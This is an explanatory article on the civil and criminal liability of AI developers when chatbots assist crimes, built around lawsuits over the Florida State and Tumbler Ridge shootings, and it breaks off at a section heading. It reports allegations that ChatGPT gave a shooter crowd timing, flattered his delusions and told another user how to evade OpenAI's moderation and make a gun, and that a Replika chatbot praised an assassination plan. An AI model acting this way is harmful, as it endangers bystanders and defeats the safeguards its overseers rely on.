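# Legal liability of AI developers when language models assist crimes

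## Two shootings, and the negligence and product claims they led to

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes replies to what users type. Its developer is the company that trains it and usually runs the chatbot built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. People have used chatbots while planning shootings, murders and frauds, and some victims are now suing the developers. Most of those suits were still at an early stage in December 2026.

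Almost none of the law involved was written with software in mind. For decades, courts have applied it to defendants such as gun sellers with drunk customers, therapists whose patients made threats, and a radio station whose listeners sped to win a prize. Lawyers in the new cases are, in effect, arguing about which of these defendants a developer resembles.

Two shootings raise the question of developer liability in different forms. Nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI had read the accused man's chats before the Florida shooting, but OpenAI had closed the British Columbia shooter's account eight months before the attack there.

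### Florida State University, April 2025

On 17 April 2025 a gunman opened fire in and around the student union of Florida State University in Tallahassee. Two men, Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba, died. Six others were wounded, according to Fortune (2026). The accused, a student named Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty, according to TVP World.

Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised Ikner on guns and ammunition, and on where and when he would find the most victims, Fortune reported. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026, relying on chat logs that Florida investigators had obtained. She alleges that Ikner asked when the student union was busiest, and that ChatGPT said weekday lunchtimes, from about 11:30 to 1:30. The shooting was over by about noon. She says he also asked how many deaths would bring a school shooting national coverage, and ChatGPT gave him an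 estimate. On the day of the attack, he asked what would follow a shooting at the university and what would happen to the shooter. ChatGPT had at one point advised him to see a therapist, and twice gave him a suicide hotline message, but according to Joshi it never passed a conversation to a human reviewer.

OpenAI denies responsibility. According to TVP World, the company says ChatGPT supplied publicly available information and did not encourage anything illegal. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) takes a similar view and objects to the word "advised", arguing that the chatbot gave neutral information in reply to questions "not obviously asked with murderous intent". Many of the questions do look innocent on their own, such as when the student union is busy, which students ask too. Joshi's case depends on reading months of conversation together, and on the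 claim that a well-designed product would have done the same.

### Tumbler Ridge, February 2026

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then shot six people dead at a school and killed herself. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) puts the number of injured at 27.

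OpenAI admits that Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT was concerning enough for it to ban her account, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). OpenAI did not tell the police, and she got around the June 2025 ban by opening a second account.

Other parts of the story come from press reports or allegations. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI employees had discussed calling the police and that the company decided against it. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar how to get past OpenAI's content moderation and how to make a 3D-printed gun. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 cites both reports in its account of the latest court filings, *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). The province of British Columbia, which has brought its own suit, alleges that OpenAI's leadership rejected an internal recommendation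 to notify police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

OpenAI replies that the plaintiffs have quoted the chats selectively. IT之家 reports that, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. These figures are good evidence that the safeguards usually worked, but they don't rule out a few harmful answers, and so many refusals to one person were also a sign that something was wrong.

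### Civil liability, criminal liability and states of mind

All of these suits are civil. The plaintiffs seek compensation and usually have to prove their case only on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and may punish a defendant who is convicted. The same events can lead to both kinds of case, and Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the Ikner chats.

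Much then depends on the defendant's state of mind. Lawyers call the guilty state of mind that a crime requires *mens rea*, and American law commonly ranks states of mind by how culpable they are. The examples below involve an imaginary developer whose chatbot helps a user defraud pensioners.

| State of mind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The defendant wants the result | The developer builds the chatbot for fraudsters and takes a share of the proceeds |
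| Knowledge | The defendant is aware of the facts, or practically certain of the result | Staff confirm that one customer is running the fraud, and keep serving that customer |
| Recklessness | The defendant sees a serious, unjustified risk and goes ahead | Testers report that the chatbot readily writes such scams, and executives release it unchanged |
| Negligence | The defendant did not see the risk but should have | Nobody ran the tests that a careful company would have run |
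| None (strict liability) | Fault is irrelevant | The developer tested with care, but the product was defective and caused the harm |

A company's state of mind normally comes from the people who work for it, so a log that no employee has opened is weak evidence that the company knew what it contained. The Florida plaintiffs are therefore mostly confined to the two lowest levels of fault. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can try to prove a higher level, and they also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter.

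### Negligence: whether OpenAI owed the victims anything

To win a negligence claim, the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and caused harm as a result.

Duty is the hardest part for the plaintiffs to establish. American law generally does not require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person's crime, so the plaintiffs need an exception to that rule. For example, someone who overhears a murder plot in a bar and goes home has acted shamefully but generally owes the victim no compensation.

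One exception covers defendants who helped to create the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another motorist off the road and killed him. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because its broadcast had led to the race. Florida courts also recognise a duty when a defendant's conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk, and Joshi alleges that ChatGPT created such a risk.

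The obvious precedent in the developers' favor is *James v. Meow Media* (2002). Parents of three girls killed in a Kentucky school shooting sued the makers of video games, a film and websites that the killer had used. A federal appeals court ruled for the companies, holding that his reaction to their products was too idiosyncratic for them to foresee. A chatbot differs from a video game in an important way because it receives the user's side of the conversation, whereas the game makers had no way to learn that this particular boy was dangerous.

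The other exception rests on a special relationship, and the leading case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient killed a young woman after telling his psychologist that he intended to, and nobody had warned her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. OpenAI denies that it has such a duty. IT之家 notes that the therapist's duty applies when a patient clearly threatens a specific target.

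The comparison with a therapist is imperfect for both sides. A therapist is trained to assess danger and knows the patient, whereas OpenAI had text from a user who might have been writing fiction. According to IT之家's summary, the Wall Street Journal's report describes repeated scenarios of gun violence and mentions no named target. But OpenAI had people whose job was to judge such text, and they judged this user too dangerous to keep. Even where a relationship exists, California courts may decline to impose a duty after weighing foreseeability, moral blame and the burden on the defendant and the community.

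Plaintiffs can also argue negligent undertaking. A person who has no duty to protect others but starts to do so must use reasonable care, at least if doing it badly increases the danger or leads others to rely on it. For example, a volunteer lifeguard who sends the other rescuers home and then leaves is liable. OpenAI undertook to screen for violent users, and on this theory it did so carelessly by closing one account and letting the same person open another. But a flawed ban probably left the public no worse off than no ban at all, and the people of Tumbler Ridge could hardly have relied on a screening process they had never heard of. Joshi's version, that OpenAI took on a duty through its stated mission to benefit all of humanity, looks weaker still, because such a general statement is very different from a promise to protect a particular campus.

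### Whether a duty to warn means surveillance

The main policy objection to such a duty is that developers could meet it only by monitoring every user. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 100 of whom are planning a killing. An excellent filter might catch 99 of them and wrongly flag only one in 10,000 of the others. It would still flag about 100,000 innocent people, and only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. The developer could report everyone flagged to the police or pay reviewers to read their private conversations.

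In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI alleging that outside contractors review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Other plaintiffs are suing OpenAI for doing too little about what it read in users' conversations.

The objection is strongest against a broad duty to find dangerous users. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can win on a much narrower duty, under which a developer that has already reviewed an account and closed it over violent content must take reasonable care in deciding whether to call the police. This duty requires no new monitoring, but it gives developers a reason to review fewer accounts, because it applies only to accounts they have reviewed. Ordinary negligence and product claims create the opposite incentive, because deliberately avoiding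 review may itself be careless. It is hard to say how well these incentives would balance in practice.

### Breach and causation

If a duty exists, the court must decide what reasonable care required. A well-known formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) treats a defendant as negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. In Tumbler Ridge, L was enormous and a single phone call would have been a small burden, but OpenAI could not have known in June 2025 which call would matter. The fair comparison is between the burden of reporting every account that looked this alarming, including the resulting wrongful police visits, and the harm all those reports together would prevent. The plaintiffs would want to learn the number of such accounts from OpenAI's records.

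To prove causation, the plaintiff must first show that the breach made a difference. British Columbia asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The RCMP is Canada's federal police force, which also serves much of the province. The assertion may be right, but eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and the claim depends on what officers would have found and had the power to do. IT之家 reports that, according to OpenAI, Van Rootselaar disliked a newer version of ChatGPT, announced that she would use other AI tools, and cut her use of ChatGPT by over 90 percent. If so, this weakens the claim that ChatGPT's later answers contributed to the attack, but not the claim that a call to the police could have prevented it.

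In the Florida case, the defence that the information was public is an argument about causation. An FSU student could find out when the union was busy by walking past it. If Ikner would have attacked at the same hour with the same guns anyway, the chatbot's answer did not cause the harm. Joshi also alleges that months of flattering conversation fed Ikner's delusions and emboldened him. The public-information defence doesn't address that claim, although it would be difficult to prove.

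The second part is legal responsibility for the harm. Under an old rule, a careless defendant wasn't liable for harm caused by a third party's deliberate crime. The modern rule has a large exception for foreseeable crimes. A hotel clerk who gives a stranger the key to a guest's room can still be liable if the stranger steals from the guest, because the risk of theft is what made handing over the key careless.

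The parties disagree about what OpenAI had to foresee. In a statement quoted by Fortune, Joshi said "OpenAI knew this would happen" because it had happened before. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what this shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If knowing the general risk is enough, almost any crime involving a chatbot is foreseeable, and carmakers and telephone companies could foresee crimes involving their products in the same way. If OpenAI had to foresee the specific crime, almost no crime would qualify unless a human read the chats. A court will probably look for something in between, such as warning signs from the particular user, which the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are much better placed to show.

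### Negligent entrustment

A related claim, negligent entrustment, covers people who supply a dangerous thing to someone they know, or have reason to know, is likely to misuse it. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court held that a woman could sue a store that had sold a rifle to her visibly drunk former boyfriend, who then shot her. Her claim depended on what the seller knew about the buyer and did not require a defect in the rifle.

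The theory fits a banned user well. The comparison with K-Mart would be close if OpenAI had reopened Van Rootselaar's account at her request, but she opened a second one, so the plaintiffs would have to show that OpenAI knew or had reason to know it was hers. They would also have to persuade a court that giving someone access to an online service counts as supplying a thing, since the classic cases involve guns and cars. The theory is weaker in Ikner's case, because no employee seems to have known anything about him.

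### Design defect

Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. A design defect is a flaw in a product's design that makes it less safe than the law requires. Liability for a design defect can be strict, which means the victim need not prove carelessness. Both buyers and bystanders can sue.

A product liability claim first requires that the chatbot count as a product, and courts have traditionally not treated ideas and information as products. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed product claims to proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the chatbot app rather than the ideas expressed in it. The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, a request to end a case early because the claim would fail even if the alleged facts were true, and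 its decision binds no other court. The distinction between the app and its ideas is also hard to apply to a chatbot, because the alleged defect may be that it produced certain words.

California has two tests for a design defect, both from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), and Joshi pleads similar ones under Florida law. Under the consumer expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Joshi says an ordinary consumer would expect ChatGPT not to help plan a school shooting. That is hard to dispute in general terms, but an ordinary consumer would also expect ChatGPT to say when a building is busy, and may have no view on whether it should connect that question with one asked weeks earlier. California courts reserve this test for products whose safety people can judge from ordinary experience,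 so a judge might well refuse to apply it.

Under the risk-benefit test, a product is defective if the dangers of its design outweigh the benefits. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits were greater. The main dispute is then over alternative designs. Joshi lists several: software that classifies a user's intent, memory that gathers warning signs across conversations, and automatic referral of alarming chats to a person. OpenAI can answer that each has drawbacks. A chatbot that treats questions about guns as evidence of murder fails hunters, novelists and worried parents, and human review raises the privacy problem again. Still, plaintiffs don't have to show that a perfect chatbot was possible. If OpenAI had an inexpensive way to spot a user who asks about school shootings, then guns, then the crowd at his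 own university, its failure to use it is the best evidence of a defect in the Florida case.

Victims will often struggle to say what went wrong inside a model, since even its developer can't fully trace why it gave a particular answer. The torts scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan has argued for combining negligence with a malfunction doctrine. In existing product law, that doctrine lets a court infer a defect from the accident itself when such accidents don't normally happen without one. If the brakes of a new car fail on the way home from the showroom, the buyer need not identify the faulty part. With chatbots, the doctrine would help most where a model did something its developer had trained it to refuse. Instructions for evading OpenAI's own moderation, if ChatGPT gave them, look like a malfunction, but telling a user that the student union is busy at lunchtime doesn't.

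Strict liability could go further, making developers liable for whatever harm their models caused, however careful they had been. American courts impose it on abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, where serious risk remains even when the operator takes care. Courts are unlikely to put a chatbot that people mostly use for homework and email in that category.

In California, AB 316, a statute in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability and point to the fault of others. OpenAI is making these arguments, and its lawyers blame the shooter.

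### Where the suits stand

In September 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit, and she replied in October that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No ruling had emerged by early December. Reese Gourley, a survivor, filed another federal suit in August, according to Sutton (2026), *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

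The Tumbler Ridge litigation (*Stacey* and others) is much larger. Victims' families filed seven suits in April 2026 and survivors filed 30 more in September, according to The New York Times (2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). In early December Judge Jacqueline Corley ordered most of the quoted chats unsealed. OpenAI had cited privacy, the continuing police investigation and a federal statute on stored communications as reasons to keep them sealed, but the judge noted that neither the RCMP nor any other British Columbian authority had asked for secrecy, IT之家 reports. OpenAI's motion to dismiss became public with few redactions on 7 December.

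OpenAI also argued in September that the cases belong in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there and the cases involve the province's "local law enforcement, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation, and schools" (quoted in Weichel). That list also points to others who could be blamed. Three days after Weichel's report, British Columbia filed its own suit in California.

The choice of court could greatly affect how much money the plaintiffs could recover. British Columbia has no strict product liability in tort, so the design claims would have to proceed as negligence. Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering, and the province's law compensates bereaved relatives mainly for financial loss. A California judge could keep the cases and still apply British Columbia law to some of the issues, which would give OpenAI part of what it wants.

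## When helping becomes aiding and abetting

A company that aided and abetted a shooting shares responsibility for the shooting itself. Aiding and abetting is a much graver finding than negligence and much harder to prove. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege it in their civil suits, and Florida prosecutors are considering it as a criminal charge.

### The criminal and civil forms

In criminal law, aiding and abetting means doing something to help another person commit a crime, with the purpose that the crime succeed. Knowing about the crime is generally not enough, according to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers to criminal liability for generative AI. A shopkeeper who sells a crowbar to a man she suspects of burglary isn't his accomplice, but she would be if she lent it to him in return for a share of the stolen jewellery.

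Civil aiding and abetting usually requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial assistance. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), Linda Hamilton had lived for years with a burglar, Bernard Welch, and kept the books for his sales of stolen goods. Welch killed a resident during a break-in. Hamilton had no part in that burglary, but a federal appeals court held her liable for the death because she had knowingly helped a criminal business in which violence was foreseeable.

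Actual knowledge is a demanding standard. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a plaintiff alleged that banks had watched customers carry large sums of cash out in unmarked duffel bags. A California appeals court held that this allegation wasn't enough, because the banks had to know of the specific wrong, not just that something looked suspicious.

Plaintiffs have a financial reason to attempt such a difficult claim. In California, a negligent defendant pays damages for grief and suffering only in proportion to its fault, and a jury might assign most of the blame to the shooter. A defendant that aided an intentional killing probably can't limit its share this way and may also owe punitive damages.

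### Whose state of mind counts

Florida's attorney general said, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026). He may be right that a person would be charged. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. Chail had told his Replika chatbot that he was an assassin. It replied that it was impressed, and later called his plan wise. In English courts, even slight encouragement is enough to make someone an accessory, so Krook thinks a human who wrote those messages would probably have been guilty.

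The law attributes guilt only to persons, which include companies but not software. One possible way to hold a developer liable is to treat its chatbot like an employee. Since *New York Central v. United States* (1909), American companies have been criminally liable for offences that employees commit in the course of their work and partly for the company's benefit. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares, but that claim required only carelessness. When an employee commits a crime that requires intent, the law attributes the employee's intent to the company. The law does not recognise a chatbot as having a mind, so it has no intent to attribute.

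Sheppard (2026), in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, accepts that this is the current law but wants to change it. She suggests allowing prosecution when a chatbot has the "functional equivalent" of a guilty mind because it was told of a serious crime and helped anyway. It is unclear whom the state would punish. If it punished the developer, the proposal would amount to strict criminal liability for a model's behavior, however careful the developer was.

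For now, prosecutors have to find the guilty mind among a company's people. In a large company, the relevant knowledge may be split between, for example, a reviewer who knows what a user wrote and an engineer who knows how the model tends to answer. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew. Courts have been much less willing to combine employees' mental states into a criminal purpose that no single employee had.

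### A murder manual

The closest American precedent on criminal instructions concerns a book. In 1993 James Perry killed a disabled eight-year-old boy, his mother and his nurse. The boy's father had hired Perry, hoping to get the child's trust fund. Perry followed at least 20 instructions from *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, according to *When The AI Says To Kill* (McHugh, 2026). Relatives of the victims sued the publisher, Paladin, for aiding and abetting the murders.

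Paladin accepted, for the purposes of its motion to end the case, that it had intended the book to help murderers, but argued that the First Amendment protected it regardless. The trial judge agreed. In 1997 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit reversed that decision in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (reprinted by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013). The judges held that the First Amendment protects abstract advocacy of lawbreaking but not detailed instructions meant to assist a crime. Paladin then settled for millions of dollars, so no jury decided whether it had aided and abetted the murders.

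The ruling also partly favors developers. The court said that the First Amendment may sometimes bar liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that information could be misused. No developer is likely to concede intent, as Paladin did. The judges thought a jury could have inferred Paladin's intent even without the concession, because the book had almost no use except to train killers, but ChatGPT has many other uses.

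But a book can't adapt to its reader, as McHugh observes, whereas a chatbot can fit its advice to one person's plan, which may make the help more substantial. Intent is harder to prove, though, because nobody at the developer chooses the words of a particular answer.

### Social networks, guns and internet service

The leading modern authority on civil aiding and abetting is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman acting for ISIS had killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub, and one victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal antiterrorism statute. The family said the companies knew that ISIS used their sites and had done too little to remove it. The justices unanimously rejected the claim. They described aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another's wrong, and held that a plaintiff with weak evidence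 of either knowledge or assistance needs stronger evidence of the other.

In Twitter v. Taamneh, the victim's family had little to show either knowledge or assistance by the companies. They knew about ISIS in general but not about this attack, and had served ISIS just as they served everyone else. The Court also found no duty requiring communication services to cut off customers after discovering that they were using the service for illicit purposes.

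The chatbot cases differ from *Taamneh* in two ways that favor the victims. Florida prosecutors say the accused in the university shooting used ChatGPT to plan it, whereas nobody alleged that the Istanbul gunman planned his attack on Twitter. ChatGPT also composes its own answers, while Twitter carried messages that other people had written. Following *Halberstam*, the Court listed six factors for judging whether help is substantial, including its amount and duration and the defendant's state of mind. Months of tailored conversation could count strongly in the plaintiffs' favor on amount and duration, but their case is weak on state of mind.

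Two years later, in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that American gunmakers had aided illegal sales to traffickers. Mexico alleged that the manufacturers knew some dealers were supplying the cartels, failed to control those dealers, and designed and marketed guns that appealed to cartel members. The Court said that Mexico had not identified particular criminal sales that the manufacturers had assisted, and that law-abiding buyers liked the same guns. It contrasted the case with *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a drug company had sold one small-town doctor far more morphine than his practice could use and had encouraged him to buy more. A general-purpose chatbot seems much closer to the guns in *Smith & Wesson* than to the morphine in *Direct Sales*.

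*Cox v. Sony* (2026) comes closer to the situation in which a company knows which customers are breaking the law. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 160,000 notices of music piracy, and Cox kept serving many of the subscribers involved. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider isn't liable merely for serving the public while knowing that some customers will infringe copyright. The provider must intend the infringement, and a plaintiff can prove intent by showing that the provider induced infringement or tailored its service to it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but objected that the majority had needlessly ruled out other theories of liability, including aiding and abetting.

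*Cox* is a copyright case, and a judge may well expect more of a company that learns of a planned murder than of one that learns of a pirated song. *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* interpret federal statutes, so they don't bind state courts on state tort law. But they draw on common law that state courts share, so a California judge would need a good reason to depart from them.

### The Tumbler Ridge claim

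The plaintiffs' argument has three parts:

1. OpenAI knew that Jesse Van Rootselaar was dangerous, because its staff had flagged her account.
2. OpenAI's design choices gave her substantial assistance.
3. OpenAI's pursuit of engagement, meaning more time spent with ChatGPT and more return visits, shows that it intended to help.

The knowledge claim is stronger than in most chatbot cases. About a dozen employees favored reporting the messages to the police, according to McHugh, but the company's leaders decided that the messages did not meet their criteria. OpenAI can reply that its staff knew about violent messages, not about an attack still eight months away. An aider needn't know every detail of a plan, but must know of some actual wrong. If the leaders honestly thought the threat wasn't credible, they did not have that knowledge, however poor their judgment was. An internal message showing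 that they thought the threat was credible would change the case.

Timing makes this harder, because OpenAI had to have the knowledge while it was giving the help. Before staff reviewed Van Rootselaar's account, no employee knew what ChatGPT was telling her. Any help after the ban came through her second account, which staff may never have connected with her. The decision not to call the police meets the timing requirement, but it was a failure to act. Under *Taamneh*, a plaintiff who relies on inaction needs especially strong evidence of both assistance and guilty knowledge.

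The obvious objection to the claim of assistance is that OpenAI built ChatGPT the same way for everybody, just as the gunmakers sold the same guns to everybody. The plaintiffs have a stronger argument if they focus on particular answers. If ChatGPT explained how to evade OpenAI's moderation and make a gun, as Mother Jones reported, that was specific help with something harmful. Just Security describes a similar practice at Backpage, a classified advertising site whose staff coached advertisers on getting prostitution ads past its moderators. Prosecutors used this coaching as evidence of criminal intent. But Backpage's staff chose to coach advertisers, whereas OpenAI's figures on refusals suggest that it had tried to train ChatGPT not to give such help.

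The argument is weakest where it infers intent from engagement. A company wants users to keep chatting because that brings in revenue, and it gains nothing from a massacre. Twitter and its co-defendants also profited from user attention, and the Supreme Court did not treat that as a wish to help ISIS. If managers rejected a safeguard because it would reduce use of the product, that would still support a finding of negligence or even recklessness, but it would not show that they wanted anyone killed.

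The plaintiffs may not need to prove such a wish, because California's usual civil test requires only knowledge and assistance. Some decisions also require an intention to help. The claim will probably still fail unless OpenAI's records show that someone recognised the second account or knew of a real plan.

### One robbery, three versions

Suppose a man who wants to rob a jeweller's asks a chatbot when the shop is likely to be least busy, without saying why. The answer may help him, but it would also help a customer who dislikes crowds. Neither the developer nor a human who gave the same answer would be aiding and abetting.

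Suppose he adds that he will rob the shop on Friday with a gun, and the chatbot answers anyway. No employee sees the conversation. A neighbour who knowingly gave him the same help could well be liable, and if she wanted the robbery to succeed, she would be an accomplice. The developer almost certainly isn't an accomplice, because none of its employees knew of the plan. The jeweller would do better to argue that the chatbot was defective, since it answered despite a plain statement of criminal purpose.

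If the developer's software flags a user's message and nobody opens the alert, the company probably doesn't have actual knowledge, although courts have yet to settle the point. But if managers have told staff to leave such alerts unopened so that the company can deny knowing, that is wilful blindness, which the law often treats as knowledge. Under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoids confirming it. Knowing that a few of a billion users must be planning crimes wouldn't meet this test.

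Finally, suppose staff read the man's plan and close his account, and he comes back under another name. If nobody recognises him, the developer may have been careless but does not know what he is doing on the new account. If a reviewer recognises him, sees that he still plans to rob the shop on Friday, and lets the chatbot go on advising him, the jeweller has a strong civil claim against the developer.

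It still might not be a crime if the reviewer was lazy or unwilling to lose a subscriber, and didn't want the robbery to succeed. Sheppard points to *People v. Lauria* (1967), in which a California court found no criminal intent in a man who ran a telephone answering service and knew that some customers were prostitutes. He charged them the usual price and gave them no special help. Sheppard thinks developers could use the same defence. But the *Lauria* court also said that a jury may sometimes infer intent from knowledge when the crime is serious enough. That inference is much easier to justify for armed robbery than for prostitution, which was a misdemeanour.

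### Florida's investigation and civil suit

Uthmeier opened the criminal investigation into OpenAI on 21 April 2026 (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*). His office relies on Florida's "principal" statute, under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. To convict, Florida juries must also find that the helper consciously intended the crime to happen, an element that is missing from the announcement.

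The Florida Attorney General's Office subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users' threats and on cooperation with the police. It also asked for organisation charts and lists of the employees working on ChatGPT. Prosecutors already had the chats, so they seem to be looking for the people who made the decisions. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, expect prosecutors to look for repeated internal warnings and for design choices made in spite of them. But OpenAI could be guilty of helping with the shooting on 17 April 2025 only because of what its people knew beforehand, which excludes anything they learned from the later review of Van Rootselaar's account.

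On 1 June 2026 the state also filed a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that, because of the defendants' conduct, mass shooters "have been aided and abetted in deadly rampages". But none of its common-law claims, which include negligence, defective design and public nuisance, is for aiding and abetting. The state also accuses OpenAI of deceptive trade practices, for which it can seek up to $10,000 per wilful violation. "Wilful" here includes cases where a company should have known its conduct was deceptive, which is far easier to prove than a purpose to assist murder.

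In late September, Uthmeier asked the judge to halt OpenAI's development of new models until the company adds safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). He made the request in the civil suit (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). No criminal charge against OpenAI or its employees had become public by early December.

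### Recklessness as another route

Prosecutors could avoid having to prove purpose by charging OpenAI with an offence of its own instead of with helping the gunman. Lawyers interviewed for The Star's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026) thought negligence or recklessness was the most plausible basis for charges. They noted that such offences are often misdemeanours, although in Florida a death caused by "culpable negligence", which is close to recklessness, is manslaughter, a felony. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, said a convincing case would probably need internal documents showing that the company recognised the risks and did not take them seriously enough.

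Past prosecutions show how strong the evidence must be. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. Prosecutors said executives had known of the flaw and put savings first, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver but not the company. Just Security contrasts these cases with *People v. Knoller* (2007), in which a California woman's dogs killed a neighbour after some 30 earlier incidents and repeated warnings. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and the state's supreme court held that awareness of endangering life could support such a conviction.

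Just Security concludes that a developer might face charges if it received repeated, credible warnings that its model was facilitating specific and imminent harm, and chose not to adopt feasible safeguards. That seems a sensible reading of the cases, and no public information about the Florida shooting comes close to meeting that standard. OpenAI's leaders did receive a specific warning about Van Rootselaar, but one alarming account gives far less notice than 30 incidents with the same dogs.

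### New criminal and civil statutes

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, also depends on intent. It forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to incite or encourage crime, self-harm or harm to others. The penalties are civil, up to $200,000 for a violation that the company can't cure. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so victims can't sue under it. The act would cover a chatbot built to recruit arsonists, but a developer whose ordinary chatbot gives a dangerous answer would have a good defence.

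In September 2026, Uthmeier proposed that Florida go further and create criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). Much would depend on the state of mind the new offence required. It would add little to the principal statute if it required purpose. With no mental element at all, a developer could be guilty because of a single answer that its safeguards failed to stop. Recklessness would be a more defensible standard, since it would reach executives who ignored serious warnings and spare those who tried to prevent the harm.

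## Whether Section 230 or free speech protects what a model writes

A plaintiff who can prove negligence or a defective design still loses if federal law bars the claim. Section 230, a 1996 statute, protects online services from liability for what other people write on them. The First Amendment limits liability for speech, even in suits between private parties. The two defences are hard to combine, because a developer using Section 230 has to argue that a chatbot's words came from someone else, while a free speech defence is easiest to make if the words are the developer's own.

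### The three conditions

The official text, GovInfo's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, forbids treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that another "information content provider" supplied. Perault (2023), in *Section 230 Won’t Protect ChatGPT*, sets out the three conditions that judges draw from it:

1. The defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, such as a website.
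2. The claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker.
3. Another information content provider supplied the information.

A defendant needs all three. The first is rarely disputed, since ChatGPT runs on servers that many people use, but a model that someone downloads and runs offline might not qualify.

An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Because of the words "in part", two parties can both be providers of the same text. If a user and a developer create a robbery plan together, the user's share doesn't protect the developer.

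Courts usually settle questions of shared authorship with a test from the Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com* (2008). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2008) explained that a site may lose Section 230 protection if it "materially contributes" to the alleged illegality, but not if it merely offers neutral tools. Roommates.com matched people looking for shared housing. It required them to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it offered menus for choosing acceptable housemates. Fair housing groups called this illegal discrimination. The court held that Section 230 did not cover the compulsory questions and menus, but did cover an open box where users could add any comments they liked. Roommates.com eventually won because the same court decided in 2012 that the housing laws don't apply to a person's choice of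 roommate.

### Who supplies a chatbot's answer

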